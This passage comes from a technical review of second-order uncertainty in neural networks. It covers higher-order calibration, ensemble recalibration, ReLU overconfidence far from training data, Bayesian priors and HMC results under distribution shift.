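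Some real differences don't show up in small snapshots. Suppose that in one group of scans, half have a true probability of 0.1 of being positive and half have 0.9. In another group, 32% have a probability of 0, 32% have 1 and 36% have 0.5. Both groups have a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.16, so pairs of labels have the same distribution in each. Because both groups are symmetric around 0.5, triples do too. But the average entropy is 0.47 bits in the first group and 0.36 in the second. The groups first differ at four labels per scan, and only slightly: all four are positive for 32.8% of scans in the first group and 34.3% in the second. Two labels per scan are therefore enough to split the variance, but splitting the entropy accurately takes more.

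Ahdritz and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10H, for which at least 50 people labelled each of the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10. The share of people who chose a label served as its true probability. The researchers trained an ordinary network, sorted the images into 100 groups by the top label and its predicted probability, and collected snapshots for half the images. For each group, the recalibrated model returns the collection of observed snapshots as its distribution. They compared it with an ensemble of eight networks and with an epinet, a small addition to a network that takes a random input and so gives a different prediction on each run. The epinet comes from *Epistemic Neural Networks* (2021). The error is the average gap between the estimated and the true aleatoric entropy:

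| Method | Average error |
|---|---|
| One label per image | 0.501 |
| Ensemble | 0.308 |
| Epinet | 0.307 |
| Two labels per image | 0.307 |
| Five labels per image | 0.158 |
| Ten labels per image | 0.088 |
| Fifty labels per image | 0.026 |

Extra labels lowered the error steeply, and the ensemble did as well as two labels per image without repeated labels. The size of the errors is harder to interpret. Ahdritz and colleagues put the average true aleatoric uncertainty at 0.17, so a model that always reported zero would have an average error of 0.17. Unless the paper scales or averages the two figures differently, the ensemble did worse than always reporting zero.

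The figures for FER+, a set of about 36,000 photographs of faces with ten emotion labels each, are more consistent with each other. The average true uncertainty was 0.6 nats, and one label per image gave an error of 0.615, about the same as always reporting zero. The error fell to 0.349 with two labels, 0.139 with four and 0.041 with ten. Training a network to predict snapshots directly worked less well, with an error of 0.355 at four labels. Such a network also needs one output for each possible snapshot, which means 92,378 outputs for ten labels per face and ten possible emotions.

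A low score on this measure is weak evidence by itself. Ahdritz and colleagues give the example of a model that is always certain of the wrong label but still estimates the aleatoric uncertainty perfectly, because every image in the dataset is clear.

### A test that needs only ordinary labels

Most datasets have one label per input, which is the appeal of the condition that Hoarau calls epistemic calibration. It compares the reported variance with the members' average squared distance from the observed frequency $r$ of the label. If $p$ is the prediction of a random member and $\bar p$ the average prediction, that distance is

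$$\mathbb{E}[(r-p)^2] = (r-\bar p)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(p)$$

so the variance cancels, and the condition requires only $r = \bar p$ for each set of members' predictions.

On truly ambiguous scans, an ensemble therefore passes whether its members split evenly between 0 and 1 or all return 0.5. Two doctors' opinions per scan would distinguish these cases, because an even split between 0 and 1 implies that doctors never disagree about a scan, whereas they disagree about ambiguous scans half the time.

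The condition requires the average prediction to be right for each pattern of members' predictions separately. For example, the members' predictions might average 80% on each of 1,000 scans. The members nearly agree on 500 scans, where 90% of patients need a cast, and differ widely on the other 500, where 70% do. The average prediction is perfectly calibrated over all 1,000 scans but off by 10 points within each half. Hoarau proves that if the condition holds, the spread gives no information about the label beyond what the average prediction already gives. The spread only helps to sort the cases, so doubling it everywhere without changing the averages or the sorting would not change the result.

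Hoarau estimates the error by sorting inputs with similar predictions into bins. For each bin, he computes the members' average squared distance from the observed frequency, then takes the gap between that and the average reported variance. The average of these gaps is the expected epistemic calibration error (EECE). If the predictions within each bin were identical, the gap would be the square of the ordinary calibration error, so predictions off by 10 percentage points would produce a gap of only 0.01.

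Hoarau made ten yes-or-no tasks from CIFAR-10, such as telling "truck" from everything else. Dropout, a deep ensemble and a last-layer Laplace approximation all had an EECE of about 0.01 or less on every task, while a random forest, which averages many decision trees, had about 0.04. Bayesian logistic regression ranked second worst among the methods that suit the framework, which Hoarau attributes to its linear decision boundary. But that rank depends on the "truck" task, where its EECE is 0.24. On the other nine tasks, its EECE rounds to 0.00.

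Binning can also produce an error where none exists. Suppose two members return 0 and 1 on one kind of ambiguous scan and 1 and 0 on another, and both kinds fall into the same bin. Each member then averages 0.5 over the bin, which matches the observed frequency, so the squared distance is 0 while the average variance is 0.25. The bin contributes an error of 0.25, although the condition holds for each kind of scan. This may account for much of the random forest's score. Its ordinary calibration error averaged only about 0.03, or 0.001 when squared, but its 100 trees can disagree in far more ways than 100 bins can separate. Hoarau acknowledges that the number of bins needed can grow exponentially with the number of members.

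### Testing by usefulness

Far more often, researchers test second-order uncertainty by whether it helps with some other task. The most common choice is OOD detection, on the reasoning that a model should be less certain of its label probabilities for unfamiliar inputs. In *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024) tested how well 18 methods separate clean photographs from mildly corrupted ones in ImageNet, a dataset with 1,000 categories. The best was the Mahalanobis method, which measures how far an image's internal features lie from those of the training classes. It returns a single number, with no distribution over label probabilities, so a method can succeed at this task without any second-order uncertainty. However, the researchers had trained it on corruptions of the same severity, and its lead disappeared at the next severity level. Even for methods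 that do return a distribution, the members' disagreement was often not the score that worked best.

A model can also do well at selective prediction without second-order uncertainty, because first-order uncertainty is enough. If the averaged probabilities are right and all mistakes are equally bad, the best cases to pass to a doctor are those where the top label has the lowest probability, however much the individual predictions vary. In the same benchmark, most methods were about as good as a single ordinary network at ranking wrong answers as more uncertain than right ones, with AUROC values within 0.014 of the network's.

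Active learning is a more direct test, because mutual information estimates how much one would learn from the next label. But the choice of examples depends only on their ranking, so an estimate ten times too small everywhere would lead to the same choices. The outcome also depends on which unlabelled examples are available and how well the network trains on the newly labelled ones, so a poor result does not necessarily mean that the uncertainty estimate is wrong.

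A joint log-loss, such as the one in the Neural Testbed of Osband and colleagues, is sensitive to the size of the uncertainty as well as its ranking. In the simplest case, each scan has two opinions, each recorded as 0 or 1. If all ensemble members give a probability of 0.5, each of the four possible pairs of labels has a probability of 1/4 and a loss of 2 bits. If half the members give 0 and half give 1, the pairs 00 and 11 have a loss of 1 bit each, but 01 and 10 have a probability of zero and an infinite loss. The split ensemble therefore does better on clear scans that the model cannot tell apart, where the two opinions agree, and infinitely worse on ambiguous scans, where they can differ. With single labels, both ensembles lose 1 bit per label in either situation.

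The testbed scores predictions of the labels of different inputs, not repeated labels of one input, so its results also depend on how a model relates inputs to one another. *Promises and Pitfalls of the Linearized Laplace in Bayesian Optimization* (2023) describes its tasks as small and artificial, and as a sanity check that indicates how promising a method is for realistic problems. Success on them may not carry over to such problems. *Epistemic Neural Networks* reports that on the testbed the epinet made better joint predictions than rival methods with less computation. On CIFAR-10H, the epinet's aleatoric error was the same as the ensemble's.

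### Whether the two estimates differ

If a model reports aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty separately, the two figures should at least be able to vary separately. Mucsányi and colleagues applied the entropy split to twelve methods, including deep ensembles, dropout and the Laplace approximation, and ranked the ImageNet images by each part. For every method, images with high epistemic uncertainty also tended to have high aleatoric uncertainty, with a rank correlation between 0.78 and 0.99 (1 means identical orders and 0 means unrelated ones). On CIFAR-10, the correlation was at least 0.88 for eleven of the twelve methods.

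Some correlation between the two parts is unavoidable, because neither can exceed the total entropy and both are therefore near zero wherever the averaged prediction is nearly certain. ImageNet also contains fewer ambiguous images than clear ones, so networks have less chance to learn the right probabilities for them. To estimate the unavoidable part, Mucsányi and colleagues compared the networks' epistemic uncertainty with the disagreement among the people who had labelled the images, and found a correlation of at most 0.45. This estimate may be too low, because human disagreement is a noisy measure with many ties, and noise weakens correlations. Still, 0.45 is far below 0.78. They also found that the Mahalanobis score and the uncertainty of an ordinary network rank images quite differently, with a correlation of only 0.15.

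A high correlation doesn't show which of the two estimates is wrong, and a low one wouldn't prove that either is right, since random estimates would also produce a low correlation. The benchmark's comparison with human disagreement tells us more about the aleatoric estimate. Nearly all methods had a rank correlation with human disagreement between 0.37 and 0.46, and because of the ties, even a perfect method could not reach 1.

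These results all come from networks trained to convergence on large datasets, where little epistemic uncertainty may remain. Mucsányi and colleagues say that small training sets might give different results. Results on small images also don't reliably predict results on larger ones. On nine of the benchmark's thirteen tasks, the correlation between the methods' rankings on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet was below 0.5.

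### What recalibration can repair

A developer who finds that a model is miscalibrated can often correct it with held-out data. Temperature scaling, the usual method, divides the model's logits, the scores it converts into probabilities, by one constant. This makes all the predictions more extreme or less extreme together. Heiss, Lambrecht and colleagues (2026), in *JUCAL*, use two constants for an ensemble. If $f_m(x)$ are the logits of member $m$ and $\bar f(x)$ is their average over the $M$ members, the new prediction is

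$$\bar p(x) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{\bar f(x) + c_2\,\big(f_m(x) - \bar f(x)\big)}{c_1}\right)$$

Softmax converts logits into probabilities. The constant $c_1$ acts as a temperature, and $c_2$ scales the differences between members. The method selects the pair of values that minimizes log-loss on held-out examples with one label each.

For example, an ensemble's two members might both give log-odds of 2 for a cast on scan A, a probability of 88%. On scan B they might give 3 and 1, which average to 84% after conversion to probabilities. With $c_1 = 1$ and $c_2 = 3$, scan A stays at 88%, but the log-odds on scan B become 5 and −1, and the average drops to 63%. Temperature scaling that lowered the averaged prediction for scan B to 63% would also lower scan A to about 66%. Two constants can therefore correct an ensemble that is overconfident where its members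 disagree but well calibrated, or even underconfident, where they agree.

Heiss and colleagues tested this on six text-classification tasks, using both the full training data and a tenth of it for each. The method reduced log-loss by up to 15%. On most of the twelve resulting datasets, recalibrated ensembles of five networks outperformed temperature-scaled ensembles of fifty. With the larger ensembles, estimated epistemic uncertainty was lower with the full training data on all six tasks, while estimated aleatoric uncertainty did not consistently fall. Heiss and colleagues take this to be consistent with theory, though Young's examples show that correct epistemic estimates need not fall as data accumulate.

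Log-loss on single labels depends only on the averaged prediction, so the fit selects $c_2$ for its effect on the average. If the average is too confident wherever the spread is large, which is the kind of failure Hoarau's condition detects, $c_2$ can lower the confidence there. The size of the new spread may still be wrong. On ambiguous scans, an ensemble split evenly between 0 and 1 has the same log-loss as one with every member at 0.5, so the fit doesn't favour the correct one. $c_2$ also can't correct an error that all the members share, since stretching a difference of zero leaves it at zero.

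### Calibration holds for one population of inputs

A model can pass every calibration test on one population and fail on another, because every kind of calibration is an average over a group of inputs, and the make-up of the group depends on where the inputs come from. Suppose a model reports, for some scans of adults, that the label probability is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.9, and that exactly half of these scans do have each probability. In a children's hospital, 90% of the scans that receive the same report have a true probability of 0.9, and the rest have 0.1. No single scan's label probability has changed, so this is pure covariate shift. The true average in this group is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, against a reported 0.5, and the true variance is 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.8² ≈ 0.06, against a reported 0.16.

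A correct report of no second-order uncertainty would remain correct under this kind of shift. If every scan in a group has a true probability of 0.5, so does every scan in any new mixture of them. The guarantee can fail only for reports of some second-order uncertainty, because their accuracy depends on the proportions of different scans.

Higher-order calibration places no constraint on the model for scans of a kind that never occurred among the adults. The theorems of Johnson and colleagues also assume that new inputs come from the same distribution as the training inputs, and Ahdritz and colleagues list OOD detection as an open problem. In an artificial example, Heiss and colleagues show that their method widens the uncertain region far from the training data, as it should. But $c_2$ is determined from held-out examples of the familiar population. A value that suits scans of adults may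 be too large or too small for scans of children, and finding out which requires labelled scans of children.

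## Does a Bayesian network become less sure far from its training data?

A Bayesian neural network trained on scans of adults is supposed to warn that its predictions for children may be unreliable, before anyone has labelled scans of children to check its calibration. The warning comes from how much the predictions vary across its weight settings, which on unfamiliar inputs depends mainly on which functions are more probable under the prior.

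D'Angelo and Henning (2021), in *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks*, give an extreme case. Suppose a model can represent only two functions, which differ at every input. Once the training data are enough to identify the right one, the posterior has no spread anywhere, however far an input is from the training data. Real networks can represent far more functions, and their uncertainty away from the data depends on how those functions behave there.

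### Why ordinary networks grow more confident with distance

Most image classifiers use ReLU units, each of which is either off or linear in its input. The patterns of on and off units divide the input space into a finite number of regions, and within each region, each logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant.

Multiplying all of an image's pixel values by an ever larger factor moves it along a straight path through these regions. The regions are convex, so the path cannot return to one it has left, and there are finitely many, so it must eventually stay in one for good. There, each logit changes at a constant rate. The label whose logit rises fastest pulls ahead of the others without limit, and its probability tends to 100%. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves this for almost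 every starting image, provided that no two labels have logits that change identically within a region. For example, with two labels and log-odds of $2d$ at distance $d$, the confidence is 88% at a distance of 1 and 99.995% at a distance of 5. Temperature scaling divides the log-odds by a constant, so it only delays the effect.

Hein and colleagues multiplied random noise images by a growing factor until the network was 99.9% confident. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on MNIST, 8.1 for CIFAR-10 and 28.1 for SVHN. Pixel values have a maximum, so these inputs were no longer valid images. But when the researchers moved them back into the valid range, at least 98.7% still received more than 95% confidence. Training the networks to be unsure about noise lowered that share to zero for MNIST and 3.4% for CIFAR-10, but only to about half for SVHN. The theorem still applies to these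 networks because they are still made of ReLU units.

Radial basis function (RBF) networks, in which each unit responds only to inputs near one training example, don't have this problem. Hein and colleagues show that these networks assign nearly equal probabilities to all labels when an input is far from every training example.

### A Gaussian over the last layer

Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, ask what changes if the weights have a Gaussian distribution. They find that a Gaussian over the last layer is enough to keep the confidence of a two-label classifier below a limit. Let $\phi$ be the outputs of the layer before the last, and let the last-layer weights have mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$. The log-odds then have mean $m = \mu^\top\phi$ and variance $v = \phi^\top\Sigma\phi$, and a standard approximation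 for the averaged prediction is

$$p(y=1 \mid x, D) \approx \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}, \qquad z = \frac{m}{\sqrt{1+\pi v/8}}$$

Far from the data, $\phi$ grows in proportion to the distance, so $m$ and $\sqrt v$ do too. The distance cancels, and $z$ tends to a constant. Suppose the log-odds have mean $2d$ and standard deviation $d$:

| Distance $d$ | Confidence using only the mean weights | Confidence averaged over the Gaussian |
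|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88.1% | 84.5% |
| 2 | 98.2% | 92.4% |
| 5 | 99.995% | 95.4% |
| 10 | almost 100% | 95.9% |
| Limit | 100% | 96.1% |

The averaged confidence rises towards a limit of 97.7%. Far enough out, every member gives a probability close to 0 or 1, and a Gaussian whose mean is two standard deviations above zero has 97.7% of its weight on the positive side. The remaining uncertainty is all disagreement between members, and it comes to only 0.16 bits out of a possible 1. For the confidence to fall to 50%, the standard deviation would have to grow faster than the mean.

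The general bound for a last-layer Gaussian replaces $z$ with $\lVert\mu\rVert / \sqrt{\pi\lambda_{\min}/8}$, where $\lambda_{\min}$ is the smallest variance of the weights in any direction. If more training data makes that variance very small, the bound approaches 100% and barely limits the network's confidence.

A wider prior lowers confidence far from the training data, but Kristiadi and colleagues point out that it also lowers confidence on familiar inputs. They therefore tuned the prior's width to favor confidence on held-out images and uncertainty on noise images. Their Laplace approximation's uncertainty on noise thus did not arise from the training data alone.

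In tests with two labels, ordinary networks were on average at least 98.8% confident on noise images multiplied by 100, while the last-layer Laplace approximation was between 51% and 68% confident. The approximation also lowered average confidence on familiar images, from between 94% and 100% to between 67% and 81%. The theorem does not cover tests with more than two labels, where the results were mixed. On noise multiplied by 2,000, the last-layer method was 17% confident with the ten labels of CIFAR-10, close to an even spread, but 99.9% confident with those of MNIST. A Laplace approximation over all the layers lowered the MNIST figure to 56%.

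Unfamiliar photographs are a more realistic test than hugely magnified noise, and on them the last-layer method made little difference to the ranking. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, it raised the AUROC from 0.958 to 0.964 on house numbers and from 0.919 to 0.927 on photographs of scenes. A child's scan is more like these unfamiliar photographs than like an adult's scan with every pixel multiplied by 2,000.

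### What infinitely wide networks show

A disappointing result from the Laplace approximation might come from the approximation rather than from Bayesian inference itself. D'Angelo and Henning avoid this problem by studying infinitely wide networks. Neal showed in the 1990s that, with a suitable prior, a network with one hidden layer becomes a Gaussian process as its width grows. Hron, Bahri and colleagues proved that the exact posterior converges as well in *Exact posterior distributions of wide Bayesian neural networks* (2020). For regression with Gaussian noise, one can then compute the posterior with linear algebra.

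A Gaussian process is defined by a mean, here zero, and a kernel $k(x,x')$, the prior covariance between the outputs at two inputs. The posterior variance at a new input $x_*$ is

$$\sigma^2(x_*) = k(x_*,x_*) - \sum_i \beta_i(x_*)\,k(x_*,x_i)$$

The first term is the prior variance at $x_*$, and the sum is the amount by which the training inputs $x_i$ reduce it. The coefficients $\beta_i$ depend on the kernel, the noise and the inputs, but not on the labels, so in this setting changing the training labels would not change the spread.

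With the RBF kernel $k(x,x') = \exp(-\lVert x-x'\rVert^2/2l^2)$, the prior variance is 1 everywhere, and observing a training input reduces the variance only within a few length scales $l$ of that input. Posterior variance is therefore low near the data and high elsewhere. D'Angelo and Henning liken this to subtracting an estimate of the data's density from a constant.

An infinitely wide ReLU network has a different kernel. For one hidden layer, a single input number, and variances of 1 for the biases and the scaled weights, it is

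$$k(x,x') = 1 + \frac{\sqrt{(1+x^2)(1+x'^2)}}{2\pi}\big(\sin\theta + (\pi-\theta)\cos\theta\big), \qquad \cos\theta = \frac{1+xx'}{\sqrt{(1+x^2)(1+x'^2)}}$$

D'Angelo and Henning give two reasons why the comparison with a density estimate fails here. The prior variance is not constant, since it equals $1 + (1+x^2)/2$ and so grows with the size of the input, and the covariance between two outputs does not simply decrease with the distance between the inputs. Both effects appear with only two training inputs, at −3 and 3, a noise variance of 0.02 and a length scale of 1 for the RBF kernel:

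| New input | Distance to nearest training input | RBF: prior variance | RBF: posterior variance | ReLU: prior variance | ReLU: posterior variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0.02 | 6 | 0.02 |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 0.98 | 14 | 0.48 |
| 0 | 3 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.5 | 0.62 |
| 6 | 3 | 1 | 1.00 | 19.5 | 1.04 |

At an input of 5, the RBF model keeps almost all of its prior variance, while the ReLU model has lost 97% of its own. The ReLU prior favours functions that continue in nearly the same direction, so knowing the output at 3 greatly narrows the likely outputs at 5. The ReLU model also has much less variance at 0 than at 6, although both are equally far from the training inputs.

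D'Angelo and Henning ran regressions on 20 points from two clusters in a plane. With the RBF kernel, posterior spread was low around the clusters and high elsewhere. With the ReLU kernel, the spread did not follow the data, although the model solved the task equally well. The spread followed the data much better in networks with cosine or RBF units, whose kernels resemble the RBF kernel. HMC sampling in finite-width networks gave similar results.

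The advantage of the RBF kernel did not carry over to images. D'Angelo and Henning trained exact Gaussian processes to tell two handwritten digits apart, then used the spread to detect other digits and pictures of clothing:

| Kernel | Test accuracy | AUROC, other digits | AUROC, clothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| RBF, length scale 1 | 99.35% | 0.849 | 0.893 |
| RBF, length scale 5 | 99.45% | 0.892 | 0.979 |
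| RBF, length scale 10 | 99.42% | 0.884 | 0.990 |
| ReLU, one hidden layer | 98.86% | 0.884 | 0.995 |

Despite its faults on two-dimensional data, the ReLU network detected clothing at least as well as any RBF kernel. D'Angelo and Henning attribute this to pixel-by-pixel distance being a poor measure of how alike two images are. Some unfamiliar images lie closer to the training images than some ordinary test digits do, so no length scale separates the two groups. The kernel argument therefore removes a reason to expect BNNs to detect unfamiliar inputs, but it does not show that they always fail.

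A small spread far from the training data is not always a mistake. D'Angelo and Henning fitted a sine wave with an RBF kernel and with a kernel that favours periodic functions. The periodic kernel halved the mean squared error on test data, from 0.029 to 0.014, but its spread did not reveal which inputs lay outside the training range. Because the true function was periodic, there was little reason for greater uncertainty there. They conclude that good generalisation and high uncertainty on unfamiliar inputs can conflict. A small spread on unfamiliar scans is a problem for someone who wants to detect them, but not for someone who wants second-order uncertainty to match the error in the label probabilities, provided that the prior's assumption is true. The training data alone cannot show that it is.

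### Gaps between clusters of data

An unfamiliar input can fall in a gap within the training data as well as outside its range. For example, a hospital might train a classifier on small children and adults and then use it on teenagers.

D'Angelo and Henning tested this case with 50 training points on two concentric rings, with radii of 3 to 4 and 8 to 9. A good detector should be uncertain in the centre and between the rings. Only the RBF kernel and the RBF network were uncertain in both places, while the ReLU networks had low spread in both.

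Approximate inference can make gaps worse. Take a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units $h_i(x)$, fix the weights into that layer, and give the output weights independent Gaussian distributions with standard deviations $s_i$, as standard variational inference does. With $s_0$ for the output bias, the variance of the output is

$$\mathrm{Var}\big(f(x)\big) = s_0^2 + \sum_i s_i^2\,h_i(x)^2$$

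Each $h_i(x)^2$ is zero up to some point and then curves upwards, so it is convex, and so is the sum. The variance midway between two inputs therefore cannot exceed the average of the variances at those inputs. If such a network has low variance at two clusters, its variance must also be low everywhere on the straight line between them.

The exact posterior does not have this restriction, because it includes correlations between weights. In the two-point example, the infinitely wide ReLU network's variance rose from 0.02 at both training inputs to 0.62 halfway between them. But on the rings, where data surround the gaps, exact inference did not help enough.

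### Does the prior favour functions that generalise?

If everything depends on the prior, someone has to defend the prior. Gelada and Buckman made this demand in a blog post that followed a dispute on Twitter. They call a prior generalisation-agnostic if it gives about the same probability to functions that predict well on new inputs and functions that predict badly. Their argument that such a prior is useless runs as follows:

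1. A neural network can fit any labels, including wrong ones. So there is a function $f_{\text{bad}}$ in the model that fits all the training data and is wrong on other inputs.
2. The true function $f^*$ also fits the training data, so the two have the same likelihood.
3. The ratio of their posterior probabilities is then the same as the ratio of their prior probabilities, which is about 1.
4. More training data does not help, because for any training set there is another such $f_{\text{bad}}$.

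For example, suppose there are ten possible scans and the prior gives equal probability to all 1,024 ways of labelling them. After eight noise-free labels, four labellings remain, one for each combination of labels on the last two scans. Each of those two scans still has a 50% chance of either label, as it did before training. The network would not be overconfident, but it would be as uncertain as possible about every scan it had not seen, even one that closely resembled its training scans, so a doctor could not use its uncertainty to tell which new scans were unfamiliar.

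The argument is valid, but it applies to real BNNs only if their priors are generalisation-agnostic. Gelada and Buckman suggest that they are. They reason that a Gaussian prior gives nearby weight settings similar density, and that training moves the weights only slightly from their starting values, whether the labels are right or wrong. They call this part of their post pure speculation. Their reasoning also has a gap, because a function's prior probability depends on how many weight settings produce it as well as on their density. Two functions can therefore have settings of equal density but very different prior probabilities.

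They also acknowledge that BNNs do generalise in practice, and suggest that this might be because approximate inference never finds the true posterior. The infinitely wide networks count against that explanation, because their posterior was exact and their accuracy on new digits was still about 99%.

Wilson and Izmailov (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization*, reply that a vague prior over weights is not a vague prior over functions. The architecture determines which functions the weights produce, and the resulting prior favours functions that generalise. For example, suppose the label is positive when the output of the infinitely wide ReLU network is above zero. With the kernel above, the prior correlation between the outputs at inputs 1 and 1.1 is 0.999, so the chance that these inputs have different labels is 1.3%. Knowing one label therefore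 almost settles the other, although the network can represent functions that give the two inputs different labels. For inputs 3 and −3, the correlation is only 0.19 and the chance of different labels is 44%, so knowing one label barely helps predict the other.

This answers the claim that flexible networks cannot learn about unseen inputs, but not the request for evidence that the prior is right about inputs far from the data. D'Angelo and Henning sampled from one network under two Gaussian priors, one of which scaled the weight variance with the width of the layer. The predictions under both priors fitted the data well, but their spread away from the data was very different. Test data from the training distribution could not have shown which prior was better. Wilson's note *The Case for Bayesian Deep Learning*, which grew out of his response to the dispute, presents averaging over weight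 settings, rather than the prior, as the distinguishing feature of the Bayesian approach. But the prior helps determine how much each setting counts in that average, and where the data do not constrain the predictions, the average depends mostly on the prior.

Researchers can also improve the prior by studying trained networks. *Bayesian Neural Network Priors Revisited* questions whether the default Gaussian reflects anyone's real beliefs about weights. It reports that neighbouring weights in image networks are strongly correlated after ordinary training and that fully connected networks have more extreme weights than a Gaussian would produce. Priors with these features improved performance on several image datasets. However, fitting the prior to networks that work on familiar data still provides no evidence about unfamiliar data.

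### A prior that changes with the new input

In an ordinary BNN, the posterior over weights is fixed before the new scan arrives. Slavutsky and Blei (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in the Presence of Distribution Shifts*, let the new input $x_*$ change the prior. They motivate this with a classifier with two input features, one of which is constant in the training data. The data then cannot separate that feature's weight from the intercept, but the prediction for a new case with a different value of the feature depends on how the two are separated.

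In this example, an ordinary posterior already becomes less certain away from the training data. If the intercept and the weight have independent priors with variance 1, and the feature is always 0.5 in training, the data can fix only the intercept plus half the weight. The weight keeps a variance of 0.8, which adds nothing to the variance of the log-odds at a feature value of 0.5 but adds 3.2 at 2.5. An argument for an adaptive prior therefore has to be based on what it adds to the ordinary posterior.

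For weights $\theta$ and training inputs $x_1, \dots, x_N$, the adaptive prior is

$$p(\theta \mid x_{1:N}, x_*) \propto \exp\left(\int \Big[\sum_{i=1}^N \log p(y \mid x_i,\theta) + \log p(y \mid x_*,\theta)\Big]dy\right)$$

With two labels, the integral becomes a sum over 0 and 1. If the weights $\theta$ give the new input $x_*$ a probability $p_*$ of label 1, the new input multiplies the prior density of $\theta$ by $p_*(1-p_*)$. Two extra training examples at $x_*$, one labelled 0 and the other labelled 1, would contribute the same factor.

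The factor is 0.25 for weight settings that return 50% and 0.0475 for settings that return 95%. Suppose that without the factor, the posterior gives probability 0.8 to settings that return 95% for a new scan and 0.2 to settings that return 50%, for an average of 86%. With the factor, the probabilities become 0.43 and 0.57, and the average drops to 69%. For a familiar scan, the settings that fit the training data return nearly the same prediction, so the factor is nearly the same for all of them and has little effect.

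The prior therefore lowers confidence where the training data do not settle the prediction, but not by increasing disagreement between settings. The toy network has three settings that return 95%, 5% and 50%, with posterior weights of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. The factor raises the weight of the 50% setting to 0.57. The average prediction stays at 50%, while the mutual information falls from 0.57 to 0.31 bits. The usual measures would therefore show more aleatoric and less epistemic uncertainty, the opposite of what they should show for an unfamiliar scan.

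The exact posterior would have to be computed afresh for each input, so Slavutsky and Blei train a second network to produce an approximation:

1. They train an ordinary network, keep everything below the last layer fixed and treat only the last layer as Bayesian.
2. A second network receives the features of the new input, together with the average features of the training inputs. It returns a mean and a width for each last-layer weight.
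3. They train the second network to make these Gaussians fit the training labels while staying close to the adaptive prior.
4. Since no shifted inputs are available at this stage, they draw many small random samples from the training data. By chance, each sample has a somewhat different make-up from the whole, and they use these samples as imitation shifts.
5. A penalty on the variation in performance between samples discourages solutions that work for some shifts and fail for others.
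6. For a real new input, they draw last-layer weights from the Gaussians that the second network returns and average the predictions.

They compared the adaptive prior with three other methods that base uncertainty on distance from the training data. In one artificial task, the inputs lay between 0 and 1, but the training data had none between 0.3 and 0.7. The adaptive prior had a calibration error of 0.011, against 0.018, 0.034 and 0.099 for the others, and its accuracy of 90% tied with the best of them. Its uncertainty was higher in the gap than near 0 and 1, as it should be. But the true label probability passes through 50% in the middle of the gap, so a network that joined the two sides smoothly would be unsure there even without second-order uncertainty. In an artificial regression task, where the test range was twice as long as the training range, the adaptive prior's typical error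 was 0.068, against 0.081 for the best of the other methods.

The tests on real data used blurred or low-contrast photographs, portraits in which an attribute common in training became rare, and three small regression datasets. The adaptive prior was the most accurate in all six classification tests and had the lowest average error on all three regression datasets. But these results don't show whether its uncertainty was right, and Slavutsky and Blei did not compare it with a deep ensemble or an ordinary BNN.

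The method requires less information about the shift than a method that trains on shifted data. It needs the new input, which is always available at prediction time, but its guarantee also requires that every kind of input it will meet occurs at least rarely in the training data. If the training data contain no scans of children, no random sample drawn from them will contain one. Slavutsky and Blei prove that, with enough random samples, at least one will probably resemble the shifted data, but how many are enough depends on the size of the shift. In the photograph tests, 10% of the training images and 90% of the test images were corrupted. About 4% of random samples of 20 training images would contain five or more corrupted ones, but the chance of 18 or more, which would match the test images, is about 1 in 6 quadrillion. The tests used ten samples, so the theorem cannot explain their results.

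## Do more exact inference and larger models give better warnings?

Practical Bayesian neural networks only approximate the posterior, so when one gives no warning about an unfamiliar input, the approximation may be the cause. If so, better inference would fix the problem. D'Angelo and Henning's infinitely wide networks had exact posteriors, but hardly anyone uses such networks. A fairer test needs a nearly exact posterior for an ordinary image classifier, which takes a huge amount of computation.

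### A nearly exact posterior for an image classifier

In their 2021 study, Izmailov and colleagues ran three HMC chains on a 20-layer network with 40,960 training images from CIFAR-10. They discarded the first 50 samples of each chain and kept the next 240, for 720 in total. Each sample took 70,248 steps, and each step needed a pass through all the training images, so the run required more than 60 million passes. The deep ensemble of 50 networks that they compared it with required 25,000.

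Nobody can prove that such a chain has reached the posterior, but separate chains should make similar predictions if they have. For about 91% of the predicted probabilities on CIFAR-10, the pooled chains had at most about 10% more variance than a single chain. Some individual weights still differed greatly between chains, but this matters less because many weight settings compute the same function.

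The researchers then tested all the methods on clean test images and on copies with 16 kinds of corruption, such as noise and blur, at five intensities. The last column shows how often a method chose the same label as HMC:

| Method | Accuracy, clean images | Accuracy, corrupted images | Agreement with HMC, corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 89.6% | 70.9% | 86.0% (between chains) |
| Single network | 83.4% | 71.0% | 72.0% |
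| Variational inference | 86.5% | 75.4% | 75.5% |
| Deep ensemble | 88.5% | 77.0% | 79.3% |
| Stochastic Langevin sampling | 89.3% | 78.8% | 78.0% |
| Cyclical stochastic HMC | 89.6% | 76.4% | 80.9% |

The last two methods are samplers that save computation by using a small batch of images for each step, which biases their samples. HMC was as accurate as the best of the other methods on clean images, but on corrupted images its accuracy dropped to the level of a single network, below every other approximation. Izmailov and colleagues suggest that doing well on corrupted images may be a sign that a Bayesian method approximates the posterior poorly.

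The chains also agreed less often on corrupted images than on clean ones, where they chose the same label 94% of the time. HMC is therefore a less reliable reference under shift. But its accuracy varied by only about one percentage point between chains, so their disagreement cannot explain the six-point gap between HMC and the deep ensemble.

HMC was somewhat better than the deep ensemble at detecting unfamiliar images. Its AUROC was 0.857 for CIFAR-100, a set of photographs with other labels, and 0.881 for house numbers, while the ensemble had 0.853 for both. The distance-based Mahalanobis method did better than both, with 0.882 and 0.991. These results are weak evidence about second-order uncertainty because the HMC score used only the confidence of the averaged prediction.

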